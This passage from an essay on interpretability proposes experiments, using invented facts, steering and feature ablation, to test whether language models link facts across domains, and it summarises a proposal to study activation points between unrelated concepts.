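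Swanson's discovery is too well known to test current models, which have read about it. Invented facts would avoid this. A researcher could train an open model on one set of documents stating that a fictional substance thins the blood, and on another set stating that patients with a fictional disease have thick blood. The wording of the shared property would vary:

1. Both sets say "viscosity".
2. One says "viscosity" and the other "thickness of the blood".
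3. One says "viscosity" and the other only describes its effects, such as blood that moves slowly through narrow vessels.

The researcher would first check that the model recalls each fact, then ask it how to treat the disease. If it proposes the substance only when both facts use the same words, its representation of the property is too close to the wording. If it fails in all three versions but succeeds when the prompt mentions the substance, the problem is retrieval. Steering would add causal evidence. If the shared representation exists but was inactive, adding the direction for "viscous blood" while the model reads about the disease should lead it to propose the substance.

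For the unit distance proof, OpenAI could look for a feature that responds to number fields and check whether it becomes active before the chain of thought mentions them. Removing the feature and rerunning the problem many times would show whether the proof depends on it. Even if it does, the model might need the feature only to write the later steps, so the comparison should stop where the idea first appears.

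### Points between unrelated concepts

These tests look for links that people can already describe. In September 2026, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues proposed in *Xeno-Interpretability* to look for distinctions that a model uses but that match no human concept. They argue that interpretability mostly finds familiar concepts because researchers choose what to look for, or keep only the features they can name.

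One of their ideas is to examine the points between two concepts from unrelated domains. If $z_A$ is the activation for "love" and $z_B$ the activation for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the points between them are

$$z(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,z_A + \alpha\,z_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Such points exist for any two vectors, so their existence alone is not informative. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether some of them lie in stable regions, affect later computation and change the model's output in a consistent way. They also describe a hypothetical feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch in a computer program. People might call all of these violated expectations, but the model could be tracking something more specific. Such a feature would be the kind of abstract representation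 that analogies between distant domains need.

Their criteria for a genuine find require researchers to locate the structure repeatedly, show by intervention that it matters, and find that human descriptions of it remain weak or unstable. Researchers should also compare its effects with those of random directions, control for the length of the activation, and confirm the result on new data. Length matters because averaging shrinks vectors. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ have length one and are at right angles, the point halfway between them has length 0.71, and the model might react to the shorter length alone.

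Some evidence suggests that points between two concepts may not mean much. Gupta and colleagues found that between neighbouring weekdays, a model's later activations stayed close to one day and then changed abruptly to the next. If the same holds for love and Gödel's theorem, the path between them would change abruptly from one concept to the other, perhaps with a region in between where the model produces nonsense.

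The proposal could help with discovery in a more limited way. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish their subject from what Artiles and colleagues call an alien space of science, which contains ideas that people can understand but are unlikely to think of. The unit distance proof belongs in that space, since experts verified and then simplified it. To find more such ideas, a researcher could test whether the midpoints of pairs with a known analogy, such as the fortress and the tumour, affect later layers differently from the midpoints of random pairs. If they do, a program could test billions of pairs without generating text about each one, and pass only the strongest candidates to a model and then to an expert.
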